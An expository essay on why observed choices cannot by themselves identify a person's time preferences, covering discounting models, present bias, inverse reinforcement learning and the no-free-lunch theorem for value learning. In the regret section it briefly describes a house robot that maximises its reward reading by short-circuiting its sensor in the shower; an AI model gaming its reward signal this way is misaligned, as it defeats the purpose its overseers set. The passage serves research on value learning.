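# Why observed behavior cannot by itself reveal a person's time preferences

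## What does it mean to infer a person's patience from what they do?

Time preference is the weight a person gives to good and bad outcomes depending on when they occur. A patient person values a benefit due next year almost as much as the same benefit today, while an impatient person values it much less. Economists' standard formula for this is the discounted utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. It assigns each future moment a number for how good it will be, multiplies that number by a weight that usually shrinks with delay, and adds up the results.

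An observer cannot see the weights directly, only behavior, such as who saves, who leaves a report until Friday night, and who pays for a gym but stays home. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that try to infer preferences from behavior, a branch of econometrics and a branch of machine learning that developed separately and arrived at much the same mathematics. Inference is difficult in both fields because behavior depends on what people want and on how well they go about getting it, and the observer sees neither.

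### The basic terms

A *policy* is the full rule that says what an agent does in every situation, including situations that never come up. ("Agent" here means anyone or anything that makes choices.) Where the agent's choices vary, the policy gives probabilities: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. A *reward function* R(s, a) gives a number for each situation and action that states how good the outcome is for the agent at that moment, leaving aside whatever comes later. The *discount function* d(t) is the weight given now to a reward that arrives t periods later, with d(0) = 1. If a plan brings rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its value today is

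d(0)r₀ + d(1)r₁ + d(2)r₂ + …

A *planner* is the process that turns an agent's values into a policy. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. This function includes everything about how the person gets from wanting to doing, including errors and biases. A pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of a policy π if p(R) = π. The simplest planner picks the best action every time. Researchers more often assume a *noisily rational* agent (many papers say "Boltzmann-rational"), who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/σ). This agent nearly always takes the best action when σ is small and chooses almost at random when σ is very large.

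It is less clear whether the discount function d(t) belongs to a person's values or to their planner. The same d(t) can describe someone who cares less about next year, which is a value, or someone who cares about next year but keeps failing to act on it, which is a fault in the planner. Researchers disagree. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) treats extra weight on the present as an error in decision-making. The economist Robert Strotz, whose 1956 paper started the modern study of the subject, found "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose preferences shift as a date approaches, as long as they take the coming shift into account.

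Economists call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. More data of the same kind therefore cannot fix a failure of identification. Someone told only that two whole numbers multiply to 12 cannot work out whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, however often they are told. Preferences, beliefs and discounting together produce a policy, and Rawat and Rust ask whether that policy could have come from only one set of them. Some failures are harmless, such as being unable to tell whether every reward has been doubled, because doubling changes neither what a perfect planner does nor how outcomes rank. Other failures leave open whether a person wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

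### Three ways to discount the future

Under *exponential discounting*, d(t) = δ^t, each period of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), the weight falls steeply at first and slowly later. *Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* keeps d(0) = 1 and sets d(t) = βδ^t for all later periods, so all later weights are multiplied by the same β and fall exponentially from the first period on. Phelps and Pollak devised this last form in 1968 to describe altruism between generations. Laibson used it in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) to describe the conflict between a consumer's present and later selves, and the last column below uses the values he chose to illustrate it.

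| Periods of delay | Exponential (δ = 0.5) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.582 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.2 | 0.576 |

The ratio between one row and the next matters most for planning. In the exponential column it is always 0.5. In the hyperbolic column it also starts at 0.5 but rises to 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8, so a one-period wait matters less the further off it is. In the quasi-hyperbolic column, nearly all the loss comes between now and the next period, and each period after that reduces the value by one percent.

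Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow (Lattimore and Hutter, *Time Consistent Discounting*, 2011). The hyperbolic formula reproduces this reversal with k = 1 and delays measured in days. Thirty days ahead, the $110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, and the $100 is worth 100/31, about 3.23. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences" for this pattern, in which the earlier of two dates gains relative weight as it approaches. In the quasi-hyperbolic form, *present bias* means a β below 1.

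Exponential discounting is still the default in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), the discount factor δ expresses a preference about time, but it can also represent the chance that the task ends at some unknown moment, and it makes learning algorithms more stable. For humans, the risk of death plays the same role as the chance that the task ends. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent who faces a probability 1 − δ of dying in each period, and cares about nothing after death, will discount a reward t periods away by exactly δ^t. A low δ may therefore reflect either a high risk of death or little concern for the future.

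### A gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example. A person can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, they can exercise or go home. If they exercise, they get the benefit one period later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefit 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), so the weights on the first three periods are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

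Seen from the start, the full plan is worth

−1 + (−16)/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1.

Going straight home is worth 0, and buying the membership without using it is worth −1, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. Then the person buys, and a period passes. The fee is in the past, exercising is now immediate, and the benefit is one period off:

−16 + 30/2 = −1.

Going home is still worth 0, so it now looks better than exercising. The rewards haven't changed, and the person has learned nothing new. At the start, the benefit had two thirds of the weight of the effort (1/3 against 1/2), so 30 units of benefit were worth 20 units of effort. At the gym door, the benefit has only half the weight of the effort, so 30 units are worth 15, one less than the 16 that exercising requires.

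Such a person's behavior depends on how they plan around the change. A *naive* agent expects to keep to its present plan. It works out the best plan, takes the first step, and then plans again without noticing that the best plan has changed, so it buys the membership and goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that its later preferences will differ and reasons backwards from them. It would leave once inside, and an unused membership is worth −1, so it never buys one. A *resolute* agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out whatever its later preferences, so it buys the membership and exercises. All three agents have the same reward and discount functions, but they follow three different policies.

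In this example, the sophisticated agent doesn't get fit, but it loses no money. Foresight can also prevent delay. Kleinberg and colleagues adapt a case from O'Donoghue and Rabin in which a task costs more the longer it waits. Suppose it costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, with β = 0.5 and no other discounting. On Thursday, the naive agent compares a cost of 1 now with half of 1.5, or 0.75, and waits, expecting to do the task on Friday. On Friday, it compares 1.5 with half of 2.25, or 1.125, and waits again, so it does the task on Saturday at the highest cost. The sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that waiting would mean doing the task on Saturday. Since 1.125 is more than 1, it does the task at once, as an agent with no present bias would.

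### Why only exponential plans hold

An exponential discounter never ends up with an unused membership. They always weight the benefit δ times as much as the effort, whether exercise is a period away or about to begin. They buy the membership and exercise if δ is above roughly 0.59, and otherwise do neither.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the weight on a future reward depends only on how far off it is, exponential discounting is the only form under which plans never change merely because time has passed. In his example, someone dividing their spending between 1957 and 1958 will choose the same division in 1956 as in 1957 only if the relative weight they give the two years is the same at both times.

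A short argument gives the formula. Take a person who is exactly indifferent between a reward x after t periods and a larger reward y after t + 1 periods, so that d(t)x = d(t + 1)y. Let t periods go by. The choice is now between x at once and y one period later, and if the person's preferences have not moved they are still indifferent, which means x = d(1)y. Putting the two equations together gives

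d(t + 1)/d(t) = d(1) for every t.

Each step multiplies the weight by the same number. Call that number δ, and the discount function is δ^t.

The theorem depends on its condition about delay. Strotz contrasts two reasons for giving weight to a glass of champagne next September 26: the date is a certain distance away, or it is his birthday. Only the distance changes as time passes, so only the first reason can unsettle a plan. Lattimore and Hutter extend the theorem to agents whose discounting may change with age, and find that plans hold exactly when the weights used at each later time are a constant multiple of the original weights on the same dates. An agent that counts every reward fully until a fixed date and nothing after it passes this test, but an agent that always counts only the current period and the next one fails. If the second agent is offered a prize of 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits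 one period, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on without end, it waits forever and collects nothing, because the next prize is always larger and always inside its two-period window.

Consistency in this sense has little to do with patience. A person with δ = 0.1 cares almost nothing about the day after tomorrow, but their discounting will never lead them to revise a plan. Skalse and Abate prove that for exponential discounters, naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all the same as optimal policies. With any other discount function, "the best policy" is ambiguous unless we specify the moment from which to judge it.

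### Working back from behavior to values

In machine learning, methods that infer a reward function from an agent's behavior are called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well on it. To work in the other direction, the researcher records what someone does in various situations, assumes a planner, and searches for rewards that would lead that planner to behave in the recorded way.

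A program can learn to predict more of the same behavior by copying a person's policy, without any theory of what the person wants. One reason to infer the person's values as well is that circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behavior alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated what Danish car owners want and used those estimates to predict how the owners would buy and sell cars under tax rates nobody had tried. They also report that Google Maps inferred travelers' preferences among routes from 110 million trips, and that recommendations based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

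The other reason is that people do not always do what they want to do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what this person values. A program that relied on that model to help the smoker would keep providing cigarettes. *Regret* is the technical term for how much value is lost, measured by the person's true values, when the program acts on the wrong ones.

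To separate the wish from the habit, though, the researcher has to assume a planner, an account of how wishes turn into habits. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that calculating how likely a behavior is, given a set of values, requires first assigning probabilities to the possible planners. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that without any assumption about the planner, any reward function fits any behavior. They call such an assumption *normative* because it concerns what counts as a value or a mistake and cannot come from observation. In practice, researchers supply it by modeling the person, and the quality of the model affects the results. Several studies reviewed in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) got better estimates of people's rewards by explicitly modeling their uncertainty or suboptimal planning.

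The gym example shows how much the inferred value of a benefit can depend on the kind of planner the observer assumes. Suppose an observer knows what the membership and the exercise cost, sees the person go straight home, and wants to know how much they value being fit. If the observer assumes a perfect planner who does not discount at all, the benefit can be worth at most 17, since anything more would have justified the total cost of 1 + 16. If the observer assumes a sophisticated hyperbolic planner with k = 1, the benefit could be worth anything up to 32, because the person knows that for any smaller benefit they would walk out once inside.

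## How can the same choices fit both a patient and an impatient person?

In the gym example, the observer assumed a discount function and tried to work out a reward. Suppose instead the observer knows the rewards exactly and wants to find out how patient the person is.

Suppose someone always takes 10 now over 15 one period later, and also prefers 10 in five periods to 15 in six. These rewards are units of value to the person, not dollars, because choices between sums of money need not reflect patience. As O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out in *Present Bias*, people who can freely borrow and save have no reason to let their patience affect a choice between sums paid at different times. They should take whichever sum is worth more at the going interest rate and spend it when they like.

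The simplest explanation is that the person plans perfectly well but is impatient. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.6 values the 15 next period at 15 × 0.6 = 9, which is less than 10. Five periods earlier, the 10 is worth 0.78 and the 15 is worth 0.70, so this person would still prefer the 10.

A patient person with δ = 0.95 would value the 15 next period at 14.25 if they could see it clearly, but each period of delay multiplies their forecast of a reward by a factor f of about 0.632. They foresee the 15 as 9.47 and multiply that by δ to get 9. They foresee the rewards five and six periods away as 1.00 and 0.95, which they discount to 0.78 and 0.70. These values match the impatient person's, so the two people make the same choices.

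In general, this person gives a reward x that is t periods away a present value of

f^t × δ^t × x = (fδ)^t x.

The two choices show only that fδ is below 2/3, since 15fδ must be less than 10. If the observer keeps raising the later reward, the person will switch at about 16.67, which gives fδ = 0.6. Further choices between dated rewards add no information. The person could have δ = 0.6 and perfect forecasts (f = 1), δ = 1 and f = 0.6, or even δ = 0.5 and f = 1.2, if they overestimate the later reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this problem.

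### Why a patient person might forecast badly

There is a reason to expect a factor like f, apart from its role in cancelling δ. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) study agents who do not discount at all. These agents imagine a future event, get a noisy but unbiased impression of how good it will be, and combine that impression with what they know about events of that kind. The noisier the impression, the more they rely on that knowledge. If such events are worth zero on average, the average forecast of a reward x is x/(1 + n), where n is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the events' true values. Distant events are harder to imagine, so n grows with delay and the forecast shrinks.

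Their example is a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Hitting it will do 4 units of damage, but most potholes do only about 1, and swerving is as bad as 2 units of damage. From far away, the driver's impression is so noisy that it deserves a weight of only one tenth, with the rest going to what most potholes do. Drivers therefore estimate the damage at 1.3 on average and stay on course. This doesn't show that they are indifferent to the next few seconds.

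The exact match with exponential discounting is a special case. For forecasts to shrink by the same factor every period, n must equal 1/f^t − 1, which for our person is 0.58 at one period, 1.51 at two and 8.95 at five. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions behind such growth "heroic". If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, the agents behave like hyperbolic discounters. Still, Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who assumes that these agents discount will estimate a discount function that reproduces their choice probabilities exactly, although the agents have no time preference.

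In one experiment, monkeys doing an abstract choice task on a screen acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 percent per second. In a foraging task with the same timing, they discounted very little. The monkeys' concern for the future is unlikely to have changed between the tasks, and it is more likely that they understood one task better.

### When distance changes the choice

Suppose the person still takes 10 now over 15 next period, but now picks 15 in six periods over 10 in five. A sound exponential planner with fixed rewards and full trust in promises can't make both choices. The first requires 15δ < 10, so δ is below 2/3, while the second requires 15δ⁶ > 10δ⁵, so δ is above 2/3. A constant f doesn't help, because fδ would have to be both below and above 2/3.

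Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95 fits both answers. The 15 next period is worth 15 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 8.55, so the person takes the 10 now. When the 10 is five periods away and the 15 is six, the rewards are worth 4.64 and 6.62, so the person picks the 15. The 0.6 doesn't affect this second choice because it multiplies both rewards. These choices alone do not establish what the 0.6 represents.

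The extra weight on the present may be part of what the person values. If so, at each moment they care more about that moment than about anything later, and they plan soundly given that preference. A payoff of 15 next period is then really worth 8.55 to them.

The same choices could also come from a planning error. The person's values are patient, and by those values the 15 is worth 14.25, but the planner, the process that turns their values into actions, multiplies the value of anything that isn't immediate by 0.6. The result is again 8.55, so they take the 10. At a distance, the true values are 7.74 and 11.03, which the planner reduces to 4.64 and 6.62, so they choose the 15. Moving β from the values into the planner changes none of the choices, because the same numbers are multiplied together either way. This also holds for plans with many steps, as long as the person expects to make the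 same later choices in both cases.

Machine learning researchers often treat short-sightedness as a planning error by convention. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person is rational if they plan with the discount factor that the task specifies, and "myopic" if they plan with a lower one. A person who plans well but cares less about the future would behave identically. There is some evidence, though, that apparent impatience reflects error. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, so impatience could not have produced it there.

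Doubt about whether later payments will arrive can produce the same choices. Suppose the person has δ = 0.95 and makes no errors, but believes that any promise of a later payment has only a 60 percent chance of being kept. The 15 next period is then worth 9 in expectation and 8.55 after discounting. At a distance the person doubts both promises equally, so the two payments are again worth 4.64 and 6.62. The doubt has to be the same for every delay, because a risk that built up period by period, like the risk of death, would act like a lower δ and produce no reversal.

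O'Donoghue and Rabin discuss this problem for experiments. Some researchers have suggested delaying the earlier payment slightly too, so that neither payment is certain. But if present bias favors only immediate payments, the delay stops both the bias and the doubt from favoring the earlier payment. Offered 10 after one period or 15 after two, the doubter and the present-biased person both value the payments at 5.70 and 8.12, so both wait for the 15.

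*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) proposes a different test, based on whether people prefer to commit themselves in advance or keep their options open. Someone who is unsure about the future has a reason to stay flexible, while someone who expects to give in to temptation has a reason to commit. The test may separate doubt about the future from present bias, but it can't show whether present bias is a value or an error, because a sophisticated person foresees taking the 10 in either case and has the same reason to prevent it.

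The observer may also have missed a reward, such as the pleasure of taking what is at hand. If taking 10 immediately brings a bonus of 5, the person compares 15 with 14.25 and takes the 10. The bonus doesn't apply when both rewards are distant, so they compare 7.74 with 11.03 and pick the later one. An observer could detect a fixed bonus by making larger offers. Given 30 now or 45 next period, this person compares 35 with 42.75 and waits, while someone with β = 0.6 compares 30 with 25.65 and takes the 30. But if the bonus is always two thirds of the immediate reward, the person compares 16.67 with 14.25. That is the same ratio as 10 to 8.55, the comparison made by someone with β = 0.6, so the observer can't tell the two people apart with any offer of this kind.

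Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014), in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a general model in which people have one utility function for immediate consumption and another for all later consumption. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the special case in which the later function is exactly β times the immediate one. They point out that the preference reversal alone doesn't establish this special case, because any large enough difference between the two functions produces the same reversal.

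How much a person wants a reward may also vary from day to day. Fernández-Villaverde and Mukherji (2002), in *Can We Really Observe Hyperbolic Discounting?*, consider exponential discounters who know how much they want something today but not how much they will want it on a later day. Those who want it enough today take the smaller reward now. When both rewards are distant, they don't know how much they will want either, so they choose the larger one. In one simulation, with a daily δ of 0.9999, 52 percent took 10 today over 11 tomorrow, and everyone preferred the 11 when both were far off. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) gets a similar reversal from a discount factor that varies at random. These explanations fit experiments that ask many people once. They are less convincing for someone who takes the 10 every time, since a person whose desire varies should sometimes wait.

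### What the wrong reading costs

A helper might have to choose for the person in the first version of the example, who takes the 10 at every distance. If the person is a sound planner with δ = 0.6, the helper should give them the 10, because the 15 is worth only 9 to them. If they are patient but forecast badly, the helper should give them the 15, which is worth 14.25 to them. Wrongly giving the 10 to the patient person loses 4.25 out of 14.25, or about 30 percent, while wrongly giving the 15 to the impatient person loses 1 out of 10, or 10 percent.

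A helper who can't tell which reading is right might therefore lean toward the 15. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) analyzes planners who see how people behave but are unsure which behavior reflects their true preferences. One rule it examines averages over the possibilities. If p is the probability that the person is truly impatient, the 15 is worth 9p + 14.25(1 − p) on average, which is more than 10 unless p is above 81 percent. A more cautious rule chooses the option with the better worst case, which is the 10, because it is worth 10 under both readings while the 15 might be worth only 9. A helper who wants to keep the largest possible regret small gives the 15, because the most that choice can lose is 1, while giving the 10 could lose 4.25.

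Some of these answers depend on the unit of measurement. Everything so far is in units of present reward. In units of next period's reward, the 15 is worth 15 under both readings, while the 10 is worth 16.67 to the impatient person and 10.53 to the patient one. The worst-case rule now favors the 15, and the 81 percent threshold falls to 73, but the percentage losses are still 30 and 10. Naik and Reck liken this difficulty to comparing the welfare of two different people, which also requires a judgment that can't be based on choices alone.

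For the person who reverses with distance, the helper's decision about 10 now or 15 next period depends on what the 0.6 is:

| What the 0.6 is | Worth of 10 now | Worth of 15 next period | Better gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value | 10 | 8.55 | 10 |
| A planning error | 10 | 14.25 | 15 |
| Doubt about promises | 10 | 8.55 if the doubt is justified, 14.25 if payment is certain | Depends on the payer |
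| Pleasure in grabbing | 10 if the helper hands it over | 14.25 | 15 |

If the 0.6 reflects doubt, the helper needs to know about the payer, not the person's character. In the last row, the person would take the 10 but is better off if someone else gives them the 15. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) describe a similar case in *Behavioral Public Economics*. A woman always splits money equally with a friend because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing, but she wishes someone else would decide to give her all of it. Her choices can't reveal this wish, because she is responsible for whatever she chooses. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) conclude more generally in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even unlimited data on choices cannot show what is good for a person without further assumptions.

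Designers of such helpers have to make some assumption. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is about AI systems with a duty to act in someone's interest, cites an argument that a helper may be obliged to be more patient than the person it serves. O'Donoghue and Rabin would likewise judge welfare with β = 1, though they acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a standard. In this example, both policies give the 15 to someone who would have taken the 10. That is the right choice if the 0.6 is a planning error, but it leaves the person 14.5 percent worse off if the 0.6 is a value.

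## What does the no-free-lunch theorem prove?

The impatient person and the bad forecaster both took 10 now over 15 later because a difference in their values cancelled a difference in their planning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, proved that such a cancellation is always possible. For any behavior and any values an observer attributes to a person, there is some planner that would produce that behavior from those values.

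### The theorem and its proof

The theorem's assumptions favor the observer. The person acts in a world with finitely many situations and actions, and the observer knows where each action leads. The observer also knows the person's whole policy π and so can predict everything the person will do, which means further observation would add nothing. Only the reward function R and the planner p are unknown, and any guess at them must satisfy p(R) = π.

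**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

This planner describes someone who would behave the same way no matter what they wanted. That is an odd belief about a person, but the theorem places no conditions on planners. Observation does rule out a few planners, since they could not produce π from any reward function, but it does not restrict the reward function alone. It also restricts the combinations of planner and reward function. For instance, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman could conclude from one set of simulated choices that the agent was either very noisy or naive about its own inconsistency.

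Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example in which the observer knows the agent's entire program. The agent keeps pressing one button until someone outside flips a switch, and then it keeps pressing another. Three accounts of what the agent wants fit this program perfectly. It may want the first button pressed, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may have wanted the second button pressed all along, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys, in which case it is rational throughout.

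### From rewards to discount functions

Armstrong and Mindermann state the theorem only for reward functions, but the proof also works for time preference. Let the planner p take two inputs, a reward function R and a discount function d. For any policy π, the planner that ignores both inputs and returns π satisfies p(R, d) = π for every R and d.

For discounting, a much less artificial planner will also do. Suppose someone behaves exactly as a sound planner with discount function d\* would. Choose any other discount function d with positive weights, and imagine a person who discounts by d but misjudges every reward t periods away by the factor d\*(t)/d(t). The present value they give to a reward x is

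d(t) × [d\*(t)/d(t)] × x = d\*(t)x,

so they make the same choice every time. The patient forecaster from the 10-or-15 example is the case d\*(t) = 0.6^t and d(t) = 0.95^t. The same behavior would also fit d(t) = 1.1^t, which describes someone who cares more about later periods than about the present but underrates them by a factor of 0.545 per period. An observer who knows every reward exactly can still attribute any positive discount function to this person.

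### Three kinds of ambiguity

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behavior leaves rewards ambiguous. Amin and Singh separated two causes of this ambiguity in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

One harmless ambiguity is the choice of units. No experiment can distinguish an agent that gets rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four places from an agent that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, but this difference matters no more than doubling every reward. For discount functions, the convention d(0) = 1 removes the corresponding ambiguity.

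The other cause is observing behavior in too few environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true, because if the agent chooses y instead once x is far enough away, y must be worth something to it. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10, even the most accurate method that used a single maze was off by more than 5.

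An experimenter who can build any environment can remove this ambiguity quickly. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter pairs off the places, lets the agent choose within each pair, and repeats this with the winners until only the best place is left. A similar tournament finds the worst. In every other place, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best place and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the gamble is worth as much to the agent as staying. Each experiment can test many places at once, so with 100 places, seven rounds find the best, seven find the worst, and seven more determine all the other rewards to within one percent of the range.

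Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of ambiguity, which comes from not knowing how rational the agent is. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always picks what is better for it. If it always picked what was worse, their procedure would reverse the true ranking, and observing the agent in more mazes would not reveal the error. The agent's behavior in a hundred mazes is its policy in one large environment that contains them all, so Theorem 1 applies to that policy too.

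The same thing happens with patience. Suppose x is worth twice as much as y, and the agent prefers x until x is seven steps further away than y. If the agent plans soundly, this suggests a δ of about 0.9, because 0.9^6 is a little more than one half and 0.9^7 a little less. But an agent with δ = 0.99 whose forecasts shrink by one eleventh with each step will switch to y at the same point in every maze.

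### What a helper stands to lose

There is a limit to how safely a helper can act without knowing which reward function is right. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for robots whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes, so it has no way to decide which to do.

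Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a helper who has watched a person and now acts on their behalf. Every policy the helper could follow has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap between the best policy and the worst. That gap is the largest possible regret. Let V be the value of the helper's policy under R, and compare R with its mirror image −R, which turns every good into an equally large bad:

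regret under R = best − V

regret under −R = V − worst

The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half of it or more. If the best policy is worth 10 under R and the worst −10, a helper whose policy is worth 4 loses 6 under R and 14 under −R. A policy worth 0 loses 10 under either reward function, and no policy has a smaller maximum loss. By Theorem 1, both R and −R fit whatever the person did, so watching the person does not lower the bound. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a related result with an agent that doesn't know which one of two places is rewarding. In the worst case, the agent can do no better than alternate between them, which forfeits half of the attainable value.

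The proof works under any fixed discount function, but it requires rewards that can change sign. If the helper knows the rewards and is unsure only about the person's patience, the bound can fail, because reversing the sign of a discount function does not produce another discount function. In the 10-or-15 example, giving the 15 risks less than a quarter of the regret that giving the 10 does. Being wrong about someone's patience can therefore be much less dangerous than being wrong about what they like and dislike.

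The bound also does not show what happens in typical cases or how often the worst case arises. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) distinguishes theorems about average performance, which depend on how likely each situation is, from theorems that hold without any such probabilities. The half-regret bound is of the second kind. Suppose the helper in the numerical example is 99 percent sure that R, not −R, is right. Following the best policy for R loses 20 if the helper is mistaken, but only 0.2 on average. Few people would instead choose the cautious policy, which loses 10 for certain.

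But the helper can't get that 99 percent confidence from watching the person. If two explanations predict exactly the same behavior, seeing more of it doesn't change their relative odds, so the confidence has to come from somewhere else. The online essay *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* grants that the theorem "seems highly theoretical", since people can usually tell what others want. It attributes this ability to the assumptions people make about each other, which are much the same from one person to the next. The essay's example is a team that trains a program to detect clickbait, roughly, posts that people click on but don't ultimately want to see. To label the training examples, the programmers have to decide which clicks are mistakes. Deciding that someone who takes the 10 is being short-sighted requires the same kind of judgment.

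### The argument and its premises

The case against reading values off behavior has four premises:

1. The most an observer can learn by watching a person is the person's whole policy.
2. The policy comes from the person's values by way of a planner.
3. If any planner is possible, every set of values fits the policy.
4. Evidence that fits every set of values equally well gives no reason to prefer one of them.

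If these premises are all true, an observer who infers someone's values must have added an assumption. Theorem 1 proves only the third, and the others are open to dispute.

What people say about their values is also behavior, so it cannot by itself reveal those values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, curses, calls themselves an idiot and blushes. Anyone watching would conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. But whatever the contestant's values, some planner would produce the same reactions from them. Treating embarrassment as a sign of failure is a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one. Evidence about how a person arrives at their choices might provide information that the policy does not, and Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of a poker player to explore that possibility.

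One reader of Armstrong's essay questioned the second premise, suggesting that because people were not assembled from a planner and a reward function, there may be no true decomposition, only more and less useful ones. Even then, an observer would need a standard of usefulness, which behavior doesn't provide. On the fourth premise, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help to choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do.

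The paper compares its conclusion to the philosopher David Hume's point that claims about what ought to be do not follow from claims about what is. Here, the person's reward function stands for the "ought" and their behavior for the "is". To infer the reward function from the behavior, the observer needs an assumption about how the reward function influences behavior.

The comparison with Hume's gap fits only part of the problem. What a person values is arguably a fact about them, and scientists routinely infer hidden facts from visible effects, as a doctor does when inferring an infection from a fever. Such inferences don't derive an "ought" from an "is". The gap matters more when the observer has to decide what counts as a mistake. Two economists could agree on every detail of how a person comes to weight later rewards by β = 0.6 and still disagree about whether the person would be better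 off without that weighting.

Economists had already reached a similar conclusion for perfectly rational people, because a person's well-being may depend on the options they had, as it did for the woman who splits money with her friend. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes an extreme case in which a person would be happiest if a painful death were imposed on them, but takes cake whenever they have a choice. Asking them to choose between a future with only death and a future with only cake doesn't help, because that is also a choice, so they will take the cake again.

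### Is the theorem trivial?

Kőszegi and Rabin call the theorem behind their example "mathematically trivial", and critics have said much the same of Theorem 1. In the published reviews of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, one reviewer saw little new in the no-free-lunch part, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound and the unknown planner merely replaces their faulty reward signal. Another objected that researchers already knew rewards were ambiguous and that existing methods perform well enough.

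Readers of Armstrong's essay objected more to the planners. One pointed out that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he thought was enough to dismiss the idea that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong agreed that any particular absurd account is easy to reject, but replied that a vast number of others remain, and that nobody had spelled out the "obvious" assumptions in enough detail to make the inference work. Another reader warned that even a mild assumption can go wrong, and gave the example of a program built on the assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. If human activity is making a terrible future more likely, the program may infer that people want that future.

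The critics are right that the constant planner shouldn't be taken seriously, but the argument about time preference doesn't depend on it. The patient person with shrinking forecasts is psychologically plausible and does fairly well by their own standards. Any assumption loose enough to allow ordinary human error will probably not rule this person out.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem is unsurprising when planners are unrestricted, and Everitt and colleagues say the same of theirs. Both want their results to make researchers state their assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as the reason to collect behavior on tasks where the rewards are already known. The useful question is then which restrictions on planners are enough.

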